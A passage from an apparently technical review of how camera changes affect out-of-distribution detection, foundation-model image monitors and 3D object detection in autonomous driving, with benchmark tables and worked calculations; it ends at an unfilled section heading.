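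| Imaginary OOD detector | If every known class is in-distribution | If the network's errors are OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | No mistakes | 6,780 missed alarms |
| Flags exactly the 6,780 errors | 6,780 false alarms | No mistakes |
| Flags everything | 10,000 false alarms | 3,220 false alarms |

The OOD detector in the second row is perfect under one definition but has a false alarm rate of 68% under the other. Replacing ResNet-50 with the largest DINOv2 model changes the right-hand column again, because that model misclassifies only about 1,570 of the captures.

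The main drawback of the model-specific definition is that it depends on the network, so nobody can label a test set as OOD once and reuse the labels for every network. The definition also counts ordinary mistakes as OOD. ResNet-50 misclassifies 13.7% of the original files, and an OOD detector would have to flag all of them even though nothing about the camera or the object is new. The engineer can also no longer tell from an alarm how to respond, since a sofa on the road requires braking and a badly exposed image requires a different exposure.

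The digits experiment has a weakness from the opposite point of view, because a small network trained on clean handwritten digits probably misreads many house numbers. If it does, many of the alarms that lowered the AUROC were useful warnings.

The definitions disagree only about known content that the network gets wrong. Both require an alarm for unknown objects and count an alarm on correctly recognised content as false. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives an example of such a false alarm. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the network's prediction, but it moved the image 38.4% towards the unfamiliar end of the ranking for ViM and 39.6% for ReAct. A longer lens would magnify the bird in much the same way.

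The same paper compared nine OOD detectors on 13 network architectures. The newer methods responded more strongly to a change in appearance than to a new class, and they were only slightly better than maximum softmax at detecting new classes. Earlier studies it reviews also found that no newer method beat maximum softmax at identifying a network's errors. This fits the ImageNet-ES results, although there ViM's scores moved in the wrong direction on the worst images.

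The driving experiments also differ in which of these two definitions they use. Henriksson and colleagues score errors, while Laskar and colleagues score unknown objects. An evaluation of a new camera could report separate alarm rates for unknown objects, known content that the network segments correctly, and known content that it segments wrongly. This would show whether the second camera's extra alarms fall on asphalt that the network still recognises, where an alarm would be a fault under any definition.

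### Letting the network choose the camera settings

*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents Lens, a system that searches for camera settings that suit a network while the camera is running. Lens photographs the scene at several settings, runs the network on every image and keeps the image with the highest softmax probability for its top class. It needs no labels and leaves the network unchanged.

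Lens was tested on ImageNet-ES and on a new dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains 192,000 photos of 1,000 printed pictures under six lighting conditions. A screen emits its own light, whereas a print is lit by the room's lamps, and *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) calls the printed version the more realistic test of room lighting. The table shows average accuracy over 12 networks, in percent. On the original files, the average was 90.7%.

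| How the setting was chosen | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| At random | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| Best single setting for all pictures, found from labels | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best setting for each picture, found from labels | 95.4 | 77.3 |

Lens beats automatic exposure by about 26 points on both datasets, but on the prints it beats one well-chosen fixed setting by only 1.5 points. The last row probably overstates what any practical system could reach, because a picture counts as correct if the network gets it right at any of the 27 settings, even by luck.

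Baek and colleagues also replaced the softmax probability with four OOD scores, which shows how well those scores identify a usable image. With ResNet-18 on ImageNet-ES, choosing images by softmax probability gave an accuracy of 73.8%. Choosing by ViM gave 53.4% and by ASH 47.2%, no better than the 54.1% from the best fixed setting. Over four networks, accuracy was on average 20.7 points higher with softmax than with the OOD scores. Excluding one very poor result, 3.2% for ASH on a single network, reduces that difference to 16.6 points.

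Capturing all 27 settings takes 2.41 seconds, which matters more on a road than in a testbed because a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time. Using only the 18 fastest settings cuts this to 0.16 seconds, or about two metres. ResNet-18's accuracy then barely drops on the screen images, but it falls from 34.6% to 25.1% on the prints. Fast settings have short shutter times and collect little light, which is a disadvantage when photographing objects that don't emit light, such as most things on a road at night.

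Lens has no results on driving data. The paper names autonomous driving as a possible use but says that existing datasets lack either the record of camera settings or the labels that segmentation and object detection would need. For those two tasks, it shows only example images of dogs. The paper also warns that a network can be confident and wrong, in which case Lens keeps a bad image.

Overconfidence could be worse for unknown objects, which the tests of Lens did not include. If the scene contains a sofa, Lens selects the exposure at which the sofa looks most like some known class. Suppose each capture has a 10% chance of making the network so confident that a softmax-based detector raises no alarm. If the captures were independent, there would be a 47% chance of at least one such capture among six, and Lens would select it. Captures of the same object resemble each other, so the real increase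 would be smaller, but developers of a car that used Lens would still need to test its OOD detector on unknown objects too.

### Simulated faults in driving images

Researchers who want to use driving scenes usually alter existing images in software. Huber's *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* presents a benchmark that simulates sensor degradation, dirt on the lens, bad weather and motion blur. Every OOD detector it tested showed weaknesses. Even changing single pixels, as an ageing sensor might, noticeably affected the performance of some.

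The single-pixel result is the most informative for sensor shift because it shows that a change far smaller than a change of camera can be enough to disturb an OOD detector. A person would hardly notice the fault, and it neither adds nor hides an object. It is less certain how often this would happen in a car, because an ISP may correct a known dead pixel or smear the fault over its neighbours before the network receives the image.

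The 2026 benchmark of artificial weather and adversarial attacks compares nine OOD detectors on simulated and real driving images. Distance-based methods slightly outperformed methods that estimate how probable an image's features are. The performance of reconstruction methods and methods based on generative adversarial networks varied more between conditions.

The benchmark treats every altered image as OOD, so its ranking could reverse under the full-spectrum definition. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to anomaly segmentation after a change of camera.

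Altering images in software, like reprocessing raw recordings, leaves the scene and its labels unchanged. Researchers can also alter road images that already contain labelled anomalies, which would fill the gap that ImageNet-ES leaves. Generating images from scratch gives still more control. *Revealing Inherent and Counterintuitive Sensitivities of Out-Of-Distribution Detection Methods* (2024) uses a dataset of synthetic images because existing photographs carry unknown traces of earlier processing.

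Such alterations reproduce less well how several properties of a real image change together. Underexposure, for example, makes an image both darker and noisier. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies at random by about its square root, so a pixel that receives 1,600 photons has a typical error of 40, or 2.5%. With a sixteenth of the light, it receives 100 photons and has a typical error of 10, or 10%. Software that divides the finished pixel values by 16 makes the image equally dark but leaves the error at 2.5%, a quarter of the error in the real image, even before counting any noise from the sensor's electronics.

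Baek and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained ResNet-50 on altered images. Strong software alterations raised its accuracy on a standard set of synthetic corruptions from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training on real captures from the validation set, without software changes to colour or texture, gave 55.8% on ImageNet-ES. Another ResNet-50, trained with the same strong alterations, scored 53.3% under automatic exposure, compared with 32.2% for the standard network. But it had also been trained on a larger image collection, so the alterations may not explain the difference.

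## Foundation-model monitors and the camera traces in their features

The anomaly scores that Baek and colleagues tested on ImageNet-ES came from a small classifier. A vision foundation model is trained on far more varied images, so its features might react less to a change of camera. Two studies from 2025 give mixed evidence for this. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues found that monitors (OOD detectors that judge whole images) built on these models recognise unusual driving images much better than older methods do. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues found that the features of many such models also reveal what kind of camera took an image and how software processed it. A monitor that reacts to these traces could flag an image of an ordinary street because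 it came from a new camera.

### How the monitor learns what is familiar

The monitor uses the Cityscapes training set as its familiar images, and a frozen encoder turns each image into a vector of at least several hundred numbers. The monitor needs no labels and no access to the driving system's perception network, so it can be used even when the supplier keeps the network's internals secret.

The study compared 19 encoders from four families. CLIP learned by matching images with captions. DINO and DINOv2 learned from images alone, by producing similar features for differently altered copies of the same image. Grounding DINO, a separate model despite its name, learned to find objects described in text.

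The next step is to describe where the training vectors lie. The simplest methods use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. One averages a new image's similarity to every training vector, and another measures its similarity to their mean. A one-class support vector machine instead learns a boundary that most training vectors satisfy. The last two methods estimate a probability density. A Gaussian mixture model adds up $K$ bell-shaped clusters,

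$$p(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(f \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

where $f$ is the feature vector and each cluster has a weight $\pi_k$, a mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$. Keser and colleagues chose $K$ with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

A normalising flow is more flexible. It learns an invertible function $g$ that moves the training vectors until they follow a standard normal distribution. The density of a new vector is then

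$$p(f) = \mathcal{N}(g(f) \mid 0, I)\,\left|\det J_g(f)\right|$$

where the determinant of the Jacobian matrix $J_g$ corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $f$. With either density, $-\log p(f)$ serves as the anomaly score.

### What the monitors caught

The benchmark uses FPR95 in its reversed sense, as the share of OOD images missed when 95% of familiar images are accepted. The table shows this miss rate as a percentage for one strong encoder from each family, all with a normalising flow.

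| Test images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 16 | 37 | 59 | 46 |
| Bravo-Synobj | 2 | 43 | 65 | 69 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, light fog | 36 | 67 | 52 | 83 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, dense fog | 0 | 21 | 9 | 54 |
| Bravo-Synflare | 5 | 47 | 33 | 80 |
| Bravo-Synrain | 0 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| ACDC fog | 8 | 4 | 35 | 46 |
| ACDC night | 2 | 23 | 27 | 31 |
| ACDC rain | 35 | 22 | 58 | 58 |
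| ACDC snow | 4 | 3 | 34 | 28 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IDD | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The first two rows test semantic shift. Lost and Found shows real hazards on German roads, such as traffic cones and lost cargo. Bravo-Synobj consists of Cityscapes images with objects added by a generative model. The next eight rows test covariate shift. Software added the fog, lens flare and rain to Cityscapes images, while ACDC contains real recordings in bad conditions. For ACDC, the monitor was trained on clear-weather images from the same dataset. The last two rows combine new objects with a new setting.

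Grounding DINO did best on most of the test sets. For comparison, Keser and colleagues ran seven established OOD detection methods on a DeepLab v3+ segmentation network. On Bravo-Synobj, these methods reached AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.61, while Grounding DINO with a flow reached 0.99. One older method, GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, matched the foundation models on dense fog and rain, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99.

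Broad pretraining helped more with objects than with weather. A network with the same architecture as Grounding DINO's encoder, but trained only on ImageNet, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the artificial rain. On Bravo-Synobj, it missed 53% of the images, compared with 2% for Grounding DINO. Encoders that Keser and colleagues trained from scratch to compress and rebuild Cityscapes images did little better than chance on the artificial rain.

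Keser and colleagues found the near-perfect results for combined shift unsurprising. They reason that two shifts together move an image further from the training data than one does. They may be right, but the difference is large. DINOv2 let through 83% of the lightly fogged images, 54% of the densely fogged ones and none of the Indian ones.

### Reading the camera from the features

Ramos and colleagues examined what else these features contain. They grouped 47 frozen encoders, which did not include Grounding DINO, by training method. Supervised encoders were trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Self-supervised encoders, including DINO and DINOv2, were trained without labels, and vision-language encoders, including CLIP, were trained on images paired with text.

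To test the effect of processing, they altered images from ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, in ways that people often don't notice. For example, they used six JPEG settings, all with quality of at least 75. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the features alone. Linear classifiers are weak, so if one succeeds, the information must be easy to find.

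A classifier using features from the best vision-language encoders identified the JPEG setting, the amount of sharpening and the amount of resizing more than 80% of the time on ImageNet. Guessing would give 17% for JPEG and 33% for the other two. Some supervised encoders came close, and accuracy was generally lowest with self-supervised ones. The interpolation method used in resizing was the hardest property to identify with every type of encoder.

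Software cannot change which camera took a photograph, so Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 images from Flickr with their camera records. They put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set. Smartphones and professional cameras also tend to photograph different subjects, and a classifier could use the subject to guess the camera. To prevent this, they masked the central 95% of every image, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects.

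Even from the remaining border, the classifier identified the camera's manufacturer with accuracy well above the 11% expected by chance among nine makers. Every vision-language encoder exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%. Some supervised encoders stayed below 20%, and no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%. The encoder types differed less here than for processing, and for a few camera settings a self-supervised encoder gave the highest accuracy.

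Whether the camera trace affects distances between images matters more for a monitor, since it doesn't train a classifier to detect the camera. Ramos and colleagues checked whether an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera as the image, smartphone or non-smartphone.

| Encoder | Type | Neighbours from the same kind of camera |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Vision-language | 70.0% |
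| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Vision-language | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | Self-supervised | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Self-supervised | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Supervised | 53.1% |

If the two kinds were equally common, an encoder that ignored the camera would give about 50%. These images were not masked, so some of the excess over 50% may come from subject matter. Training type is only a rough guide, since MoCo v3's result in the table is close to SigLIP's.

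A further test controls for subject matter. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then took one photograph as a query and used each encoder to find its partner among other candidates. Some encoders almost always succeeded when the other candidates came from the kind of camera not used for the query. Every encoder did worse when those candidates came from the same kind of camera as the query, and one with near-perfect results could fall below 85%. The vision-language encoders lost the most. In their features, photographs of different objects taken with the same kind of camera could be more similar than photographs of the same object taken with different kinds.

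### Why a harmless trace can still set off a monitor

These traces do little damage in most everyday uses. Ramos and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours in a labelled training set. When all the training images had one JPEG setting and the test image had another, accuracy fell only slightly. A driving system trained on images from one camera and used with another is in the same situation. Accuracy changed much more when the setting was correlated with the class, for example when only images of the wrong classes shared the test image's setting. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and self-supervised encoders were again the least affected.

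A simple model explains the difference. Suppose a feature vector is the sum of a content part $c$ and a camera trace $t$. A test image from camera 2 then lies at a squared distance from training image $i$, taken with camera 1, of

$$\|c - c_i\|^2 + 2\,(c - c_i)\cdot(t_2 - t_1) + \|t_2 - t_1\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every training image. If the trace lies in directions that content does not use, the middle term is zero and the order of the neighbours does not change. Suppose the content distance is 4 to an image of the right class and 6 to one of the wrong class, and the trace adds 3. The distances become 7 and 9, so the right-class image is still nearer. If only the wrong-class image shares the test image's trace, the distances become 7 and 6, and the wrong-class image is nearer.

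A monitor has no such protection. It compares the distance itself with a threshold, so the added 3 counts in full whatever the picture shows.

A density model can make this worse. Suppose feature vectors have length 1, and one direction, which responds to the camera, has a standard deviation of only 0.01 in the training data. A second camera shifts it by 0.05. Cosine similarity to the training images drops by about 0.1%, which hardly matters. But under a Gaussian density, which scales distance as the Mahalanobis score does, the squared distance rises by $(0.05/0.01)^2 = 25$. With 100 independent directions and a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 50% on images from the second camera.

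The benchmark gives some support to this reasoning. With Grounding DINO's features, average cosine similarity missed 51% of the images with lens flare, the Gaussian mixture missed 26% and the flow missed 5%. In light fog, they missed 85%, 79% and 36%, respectively. The methods that best detect faint changes in appearance are probably also the most likely to detect a change of camera. However, the flow did not always do best. With features from CLIP's largest convolutional encoder, it missed 23% of the night images, while average similarity missed 9%.

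Keser and colleagues suggest that the monitors are more sensitive to faults at the sensor than to changes in the scene. Grounding DINO caught every image with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed about a third of ACDC's rain images, which mostly show wet roads rather than falling rain. Such a bias would be a problem for the engineer, but the evidence for it is weak. The artificial drops may just be easier to see, and CLIP showed the opposite pattern, missing 47% of lens flare, which also arises in the camera, but only 3% of real snow.

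Ramos and colleagues suspected that self-supervised encoders have weaker traces of image processing in their features because their training varies colour and blur so heavily. To test this, they trained a CLIP-style model with and without such variation. The variation greatly reduced the processing traces and their influence on classification, but it reduced the camera traces less consistently. It can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP was trained without heavy variation and its features still reveal less about JPEG compression than CLIP's do.

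If training makes an encoder insensitive to blur and colour, it may also make it insensitive to fog. DINOv2 fits this pattern, since its features held weak camera traces in one study and it had the highest miss rates for artificial fog in the other. The original DINO fits it less well, since it missed only 9% of the dense fog.

### Which comparisons also change the camera

The monitoring benchmark does not report which cameras recorded its datasets, but what is known about their origin allows a rough sorting.

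| Familiar images | Test images | Different camera? | Other possible cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Lost and Found | Apparently not | Different streets |
| Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes and Bravo | No, software altered Cityscapes images | Traces of the software |
| ACDC, clear weather | ACDC, bad conditions | Probably not | Light, wet roads, camera gain |
| Cityscapes | RoadObstacle21 | Probably | Different roads |
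| Cityscapes | IDD | Almost certainly | Country, traffic, buildings |

Chan and colleagues describe Lost and Found as sharing its recording set-up with Cityscapes. IDD comes from another team in another country, and its images have a different average size. The two comparisons in which the camera probably changed are the two with almost no misses. No experiment in the benchmark tests whether the camera is the cause, and much else about the recordings changed too.

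The results by encoder also don't show whether camera traces cause the separation. If they did, encoders with weak traces should separate the datasets less well. DINO does miss a few Indian images, and another version of it misses 26%. But DINOv2 misses none, although its traces are among the weakest. It may be able to separate the datasets by auto-rickshaws, signs and unpaved roadsides alone. DINOv2 was also trained on Cityscapes images, which could affect how it places them relative to images of other streets.

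A monitor can tell datasets apart even when the camera is the same. In Lost and Found, the whole image counts as OOD, although the obstacles in it can be small. If its streets are emptier than those of Cityscapes, a monitor could flag an image for its layout and still be scored as having detected the obstacle. Bravo-Synobj avoids this by inserting objects into the original street scenes. CLIP's miss rate with the Gaussian mixture rises from 23% on Lost and Found to 53% on Bravo-Synobj, which is consistent with the streets having helped on Lost and Found. But its AUROC is 0.94 on both, and Grounding DINO does better on Bravo-Synobj, so the comparison is inconclusive.

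A generative model painted the inserted objects, so a monitor might react to traces of that model rather than to the objects themselves. Ramos and colleagues note that other researchers use vision-language encoders to identify generated images, and presume that this ability has the same root as the camera traces in the encoders' features. Researchers could test for this problem by having the same generative model repaint a patch of ordinary road and checking whether the monitor still raises an alarm.

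Other models share this weakness, as the digits experiment by Yang, Zhou and Liu showed. Ramos and colleagues also cite earlier work in which classifiers learned to identify which dataset an image came from with accuracy far above chance. The engineer would learn more from a monitor's alarm rate on ordinary streets recorded by a second camera, but the benchmark includes no such recordings.

### Whether an alarm about a new camera is useful

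A defender of the monitor could argue that the reason an image is unusual doesn't matter. If the perception network does worse on the second camera's images, an alarm is justified, and it is correct under the model-specific definition of OOD.

Keser and colleagues tested whether the score tracks perception errors. They took three DeepLab v3+ networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on IDD. They used Grounding DINO with a flow to rank the Indian images by how well they fitted the Cityscapes density, then discarded the worst-fitting images and measured mIoU, in percent, on the rest.

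| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Best-fitting 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Best-fitting 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Best-fitting 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

The score carries a modest amount of information about errors. Using it to discard three quarters of the images raises mIoU by four to six points, while discarding images at random would leave mIoU roughly unchanged. Henriksson and colleagues' ResNet101 DeepLab scored 81.0% on Cityscapes. If the DeepLab model used here is similar, it scores about 30 points lower on even the best-fitting Indian images.

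If mIoU averaged evenly over images, which is only roughly true, the ResNet-50 network's mIoU would be about 49%, 44%, 40% and 40% on the four quarters, from best-fitting to worst. The monitor's score would then separate the easier images from the rest but not the third quarter from the fourth. Mean accuracy (the share of each class's pixels labelled correctly, averaged over classes) rose by only 1.3 to 2.4 points with the strictest filter. So most of the gain in mIoU seems to come from fewer pixels wrongly assigned to a class, or from a different mix of classes in the remaining images.

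Perception is poor on IDD as a whole, so a warning on every image would be reasonable, but it would not distinguish the worse frames from the better ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, this monitor flags practically all of IDD, including the quarter on which the networks did best. The filter worked only because Keser and colleagues took their cut-offs from the IDD images themselves. They also assumed that a perfect backup handles every rejected image, but no backup driver could take over for an entire journey each time the car uses its new camera.

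The test also compares Indian images with one another, so it shows that the score follows differences in difficulty within one dataset, but not that a jump in the score between two cameras means a loss of accuracy. The score can jump without such a loss. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, swapping the colour filter altered every pixel but hardly affected car detection. The monitor also gives an image the same score whichever network is in use, although the ResNet-101 and MobileNetV3 networks differ by more than 11 points on the same images.

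KITTI-360 would be a harder test of the defender's argument. Its camera differs from the Cityscapes camera, yet Henriksson and colleagues' ResNet101 DeepLab easily met their illustrative safety requirement on its images. If a foundation-model monitor flagged all of those images, as it flagged the Indian ones, it would reject many images that the network segments well because of where they came from.

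## Testing object detectors across camera rigs and driving datasets

When a monitor flags Indian streets, the cause could be the camera, the country or the traffic, because all three changed together. A driving simulator can change only the cameras and keep the rest fixed. Researchers have run such experiments, but they measured 3D object detection, in which a network locates objects of known classes, such as cars and pedestrians, in three-dimensional space. They didn't measure OOD detection. None of the studies below reports an anomaly score, so their results don't show how many false alarms the engineer should expect in the second car, but they do show how to isolate the effect of a camera.

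### Transfer matrices and the relative gap

A camera rig is all the cameras on a vehicle, with their intrinsics (focal length and related internal geometry) and extrinsics (position and orientation on the vehicle). To compare rigs, researchers train a separate network on images from each rig and test every network on every rig. The scores form a transfer matrix, with one row per training rig and one column per test rig. The diagonal holds each network's score on its own rig. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which is the average precision for correctly placed boxes, averaged over the object classes.

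Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, express each loss as a relative gap. For a network trained on rig A and tested on rig B, it is

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{\mathrm{mAP}(A \to A) - \mathrm{mAP}(A \to B)}{\mathrm{mAP}(A \to A)}$$

Suppose a network trained on rig A has an mAP of 50% on A and 30% on B, a relative gap of 40%, while a network trained on B reaches only 45% on B, perhaps because B's cameras sit lower and capture less of the scene. Then 5 of the 20 lost points would remain after retraining on B, and only the other 15 come from the rig being unfamiliar. The full matrix of training and test rigs separates these two causes, which the relative gap combines. It did so when Liu and colleagues swapped simulated sensors.

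### The same scenes through 14 rigs

Bader and colleagues built Plentiful CARLA Camera Rigs, a benchmark that uses the driving simulator CARLA. They recorded the movements of all simulated traffic once, then replayed the same scenes for each of 14 rigs. The benchmark has 115 scenes of 30 seconds each, including 80 for training and validation and 30 for testing. Every image is 1280 × 720 pixels.

The base rig is an SUV with eight cameras, each with a 65-degree field of view. Five variants each change one property. One rotates the cameras, one moves them, one widens the field of view to 90 degrees, one has six cameras and one has ten. The other eight rigs differ from the base in several ways at once. They include a sports car with four 120-degree cameras, a fire engine and a heavy goods vehicle.

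The labels differ slightly between rigs because an object counts only if the rig's cameras can see it. The six-camera variant has 11% fewer labelled objects than the ten-camera one.

The benchmark tests four networks, all of which combine the camera images into one 3D representation. BEVDet and BEVFusion estimate the depth of image features and place them on a grid seen from above, known as a bird's-eye view (BEV). Fast-BEV projects image features into a grid of 3D cells. PETR adds 3D position information to the image features, then searches them using object queries, which are candidate objects that the network refines step by step. BEVFusion can also use LiDAR, but the benchmark runs it on camera images alone.

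BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR failed almost completely when the field of view differed from the one they were trained on. Fast-BEV and PETR also did badly on the fire engine and the goods vehicle. Since the scenes were identical, differences in location or weather cannot explain these poor results.

There is a simple geometric explanation. Widening the field of view from 65 to 90 degrees at a fixed image width shrinks an object near the centre of the image to 64% of its former size. A network that estimates distance from apparent size would then place a car 20 m away at about 31 m. It might still recognise the car, but the evaluation counts a misplaced box as an error.

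Anomaly segmentation doesn't need to estimate distance, so the same lens change could harm it much less. A collapse in 3D object detection is therefore weak evidence that an OOD detector would fail too.

The networks also performed poorly on their own rigs. Averaged over the rigs, BEVFusion reached an mAP of 0.163, BEVDet 0.155, PETR 0.149 and Fast-BEV 0.090, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.01 is about 6% of BEVFusion's score and 11% of Fast-BEV's, so small fluctuations can look large in relative terms. Such fluctuations can't explain the near-total failures, but they could account for small differences between rigs.

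### Predicting the loss from the camera geometry

Bader and colleagues also tried to predict which rig changes would do the most harm, using only the cameras' positions, orientations and fields of view. For camera $i$ on rig A and camera $j$ on rig B, they define the cost

$$C_{ij} = w_1 \, p_{ij} + w_2 \, \theta_{ij} + w_3 \, v_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the distance between the two cameras, $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between their orientations, $v_{ij}$ is the difference between their fields of view, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are weights. An algorithm pairs the cameras of the two rigs so that the total cost is as low as possible. If the rigs have $N_A$ and $N_B$ cameras, the number of pairs $M$ is the smaller of the two. The Rig Contrastive Distance is then

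$$\mathrm{RigCD}(A,B) = \alpha \, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{\text{pairs}} C_{ij} + (1-\alpha) \, \frac{|N_A - N_B|}{\max(N_A, N_B)}$$

The final term penalises a difference in the number of cameras. Bader and colleagues fitted the weights and a factor $K$, which converts the distance into a predicted relative gap, to the losses measured on the base rig and its variants. They then checked how well the distance ranked the losses between the other rigs, not used for fitting. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

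| Network | Full formula | Without translation | Without rotation | Without field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| BEVFusion | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| PETR | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Fast-BEV | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Bader and colleagues conclude from the fitted weights that translation, a change in camera position, is the main cause of the losses. The weight on translation is between 2.2 and 2.4 for BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR, while the weight on field of view is at most 0.29. But the table supports this conclusion only for PETR. For BEVDet and BEVFusion, dropping translation hardly changes the correlation, while dropping field of view more than halves it.

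The weights are misleading because they multiply quantities in different units. Bader and colleagues measure the variety of cameras within one rig with a related formula, which implies degrees for field of view and radians for rotation. If RigCD uses the same units, and metres for position, the fitted formula predicts the following relative gaps for changes to the eight-camera base rig.

| Change | BEVDet | BEVFusion | PETR |
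|---|---|---|---|
| Field of view from 65 to 90 degrees | 89% | 90% | 76% |
| Every camera moved by 0.5 m | 19% | 14% | 32% |
| Every camera rotated by 10 degrees | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Two cameras removed | 2% | 3% | 10% |

These values are predictions, but the top row agrees with the near-total failures that the benchmark found. If the formula used radians for field of view, it would predict a gap of less than 2% for that row. Translation has the largest weight because a metre is a much larger change than a degree. For BEVDet, changing to a 90-degree lens lowers performance as much as moving every camera by 2.3 m.

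The ablation results also depend on which rigs the benchmark contains. Their fields of view range from 65 to 120 degrees, so field of view could have a large effect. If every vehicle in a fleet used the same lens, camera position would explain more of the differences.

Fast-BEV's low correlation probably comes from a failed fit. Its three weights and its factor $K$ are all exactly 1, which suggests that the fitting never moved from its starting values. With equal weights, a difference of 25 degrees counts as much as 25 m, so field of view outweighs the other differences. Removing field of view raises the correlation from 0.10 to 0.68. When Bader and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all four networks together, Fast-BEV's correlation rose to 0.59, and the other three still reached 0.68 to 0.74.

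RigCD is symmetric, so it predicts the same loss from rig A to rig B as from B to A. The measured losses sometimes differed by direction. BEVFusion and BEVDet transferred better after training on some of the more complex rigs, such as those of the fire engine and the goods vehicle.

Mixing rigs in training did not solve the problem either. Bader and colleagues trained BEVFusion on images from six rigs, using the same total amount of data as for one rig. On three unseen rigs, it still scored 38%, 48% and 71% below networks trained on those rigs. This was better than the average for training on a single rig, but worse than the best single-rig results.

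The benchmark leaves out lens distortion and all photometric differences, such as colour, noise and image processing. If the engineer's two cars had cameras with the same geometry but different ISPs, their RigCD would be zero, yet the second camera could still raise the anomaly scores of ordinary asphalt.

### From an SUV to a subcompact car

In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) compared only two rigs but trained on far more data. Their dataset, CamShift, also comes from CARLA and has 700 training scenes and 150 validation scenes. Two six-camera rigs with identical intrinsics recorded each scene at the same time from the same simulated vehicle. One rig has the camera positions of an SUV, and the other imitates a subcompact car, with cameras 50 cm lower, 90 cm closer together from front to rear and 20 cm closer from side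 to side.

The table shows mAP on the subcompact rig, in percent. The rightmost two columns concern a method for adapting the training images.

| Network | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on adapted SUV images | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 | 82% |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 | 70% |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 | 78% |
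| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 | 1% |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 23% |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 | 13% |

Moving the cameras lowered scores by 8 to 35 points, depending on the network. The baseline is networks trained on the subcompact rig, so these losses exclude the extra difficulty of that rig. It is harder because parked cars block more of the view from its lower cameras. On average, networks trained and tested on the subcompact rig scored about 3.5 points less than those trained and tested on the SUV rig.

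The relative gap, as Bader and colleagues define it, includes the difficulty of the new rig itself. DETR3D scores 51.6% on the SUV rig it was trained for and 29.7% on the subcompact rig, a relative gap of 42%. The second score is only 36% lower than that of a DETR3D trained for the subcompact.

CamShift also allows a rough check of RigCD on another team's data. If the shortening is split equally between the front and rear of the vehicle, each camera moves by about 0.7 m, and the formula predicts a relative gap of about 26% for BEVDet and 44% for PETR. The measured gaps are 33% and 68%, so the formula correctly predicts that PETR is the more sensitive network but underestimates both losses. Bader and colleagues themselves call absolute predictions somewhat unstable.

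#### Why some networks lose less

BEVFormer and its single-frame version, BEVFormer-S, keep a fixed grid of positions on the ground around the car. They use the camera's calibration to calculate where each position appears in the image, then collect the features there. Moving a camera to a different place on the car changes this calculation but not the grid.

BEVDet estimates the depth of each image feature and uses it to place the feature on a bird's-eye-view grid. A network that has learned depth from one camera height can therefore misplace objects seen from another. DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR use object queries instead of a grid. Embacher and colleagues suggest that the refinement of these queries overfits to the training rig.

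Location errors support this account. On the subcompact rig, PETR's predicted object positions were off by an average of 0.74 m when it was trained on that rig and 1.25 m when it was trained on SUV images. BEVFormer's error rose only from 0.45 m to 0.61 m. StreamPETR, which also uses earlier frames, had the largest increase, from 0.61 m to 1.22 m, so using earlier frames did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

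#### Redrawing the training images

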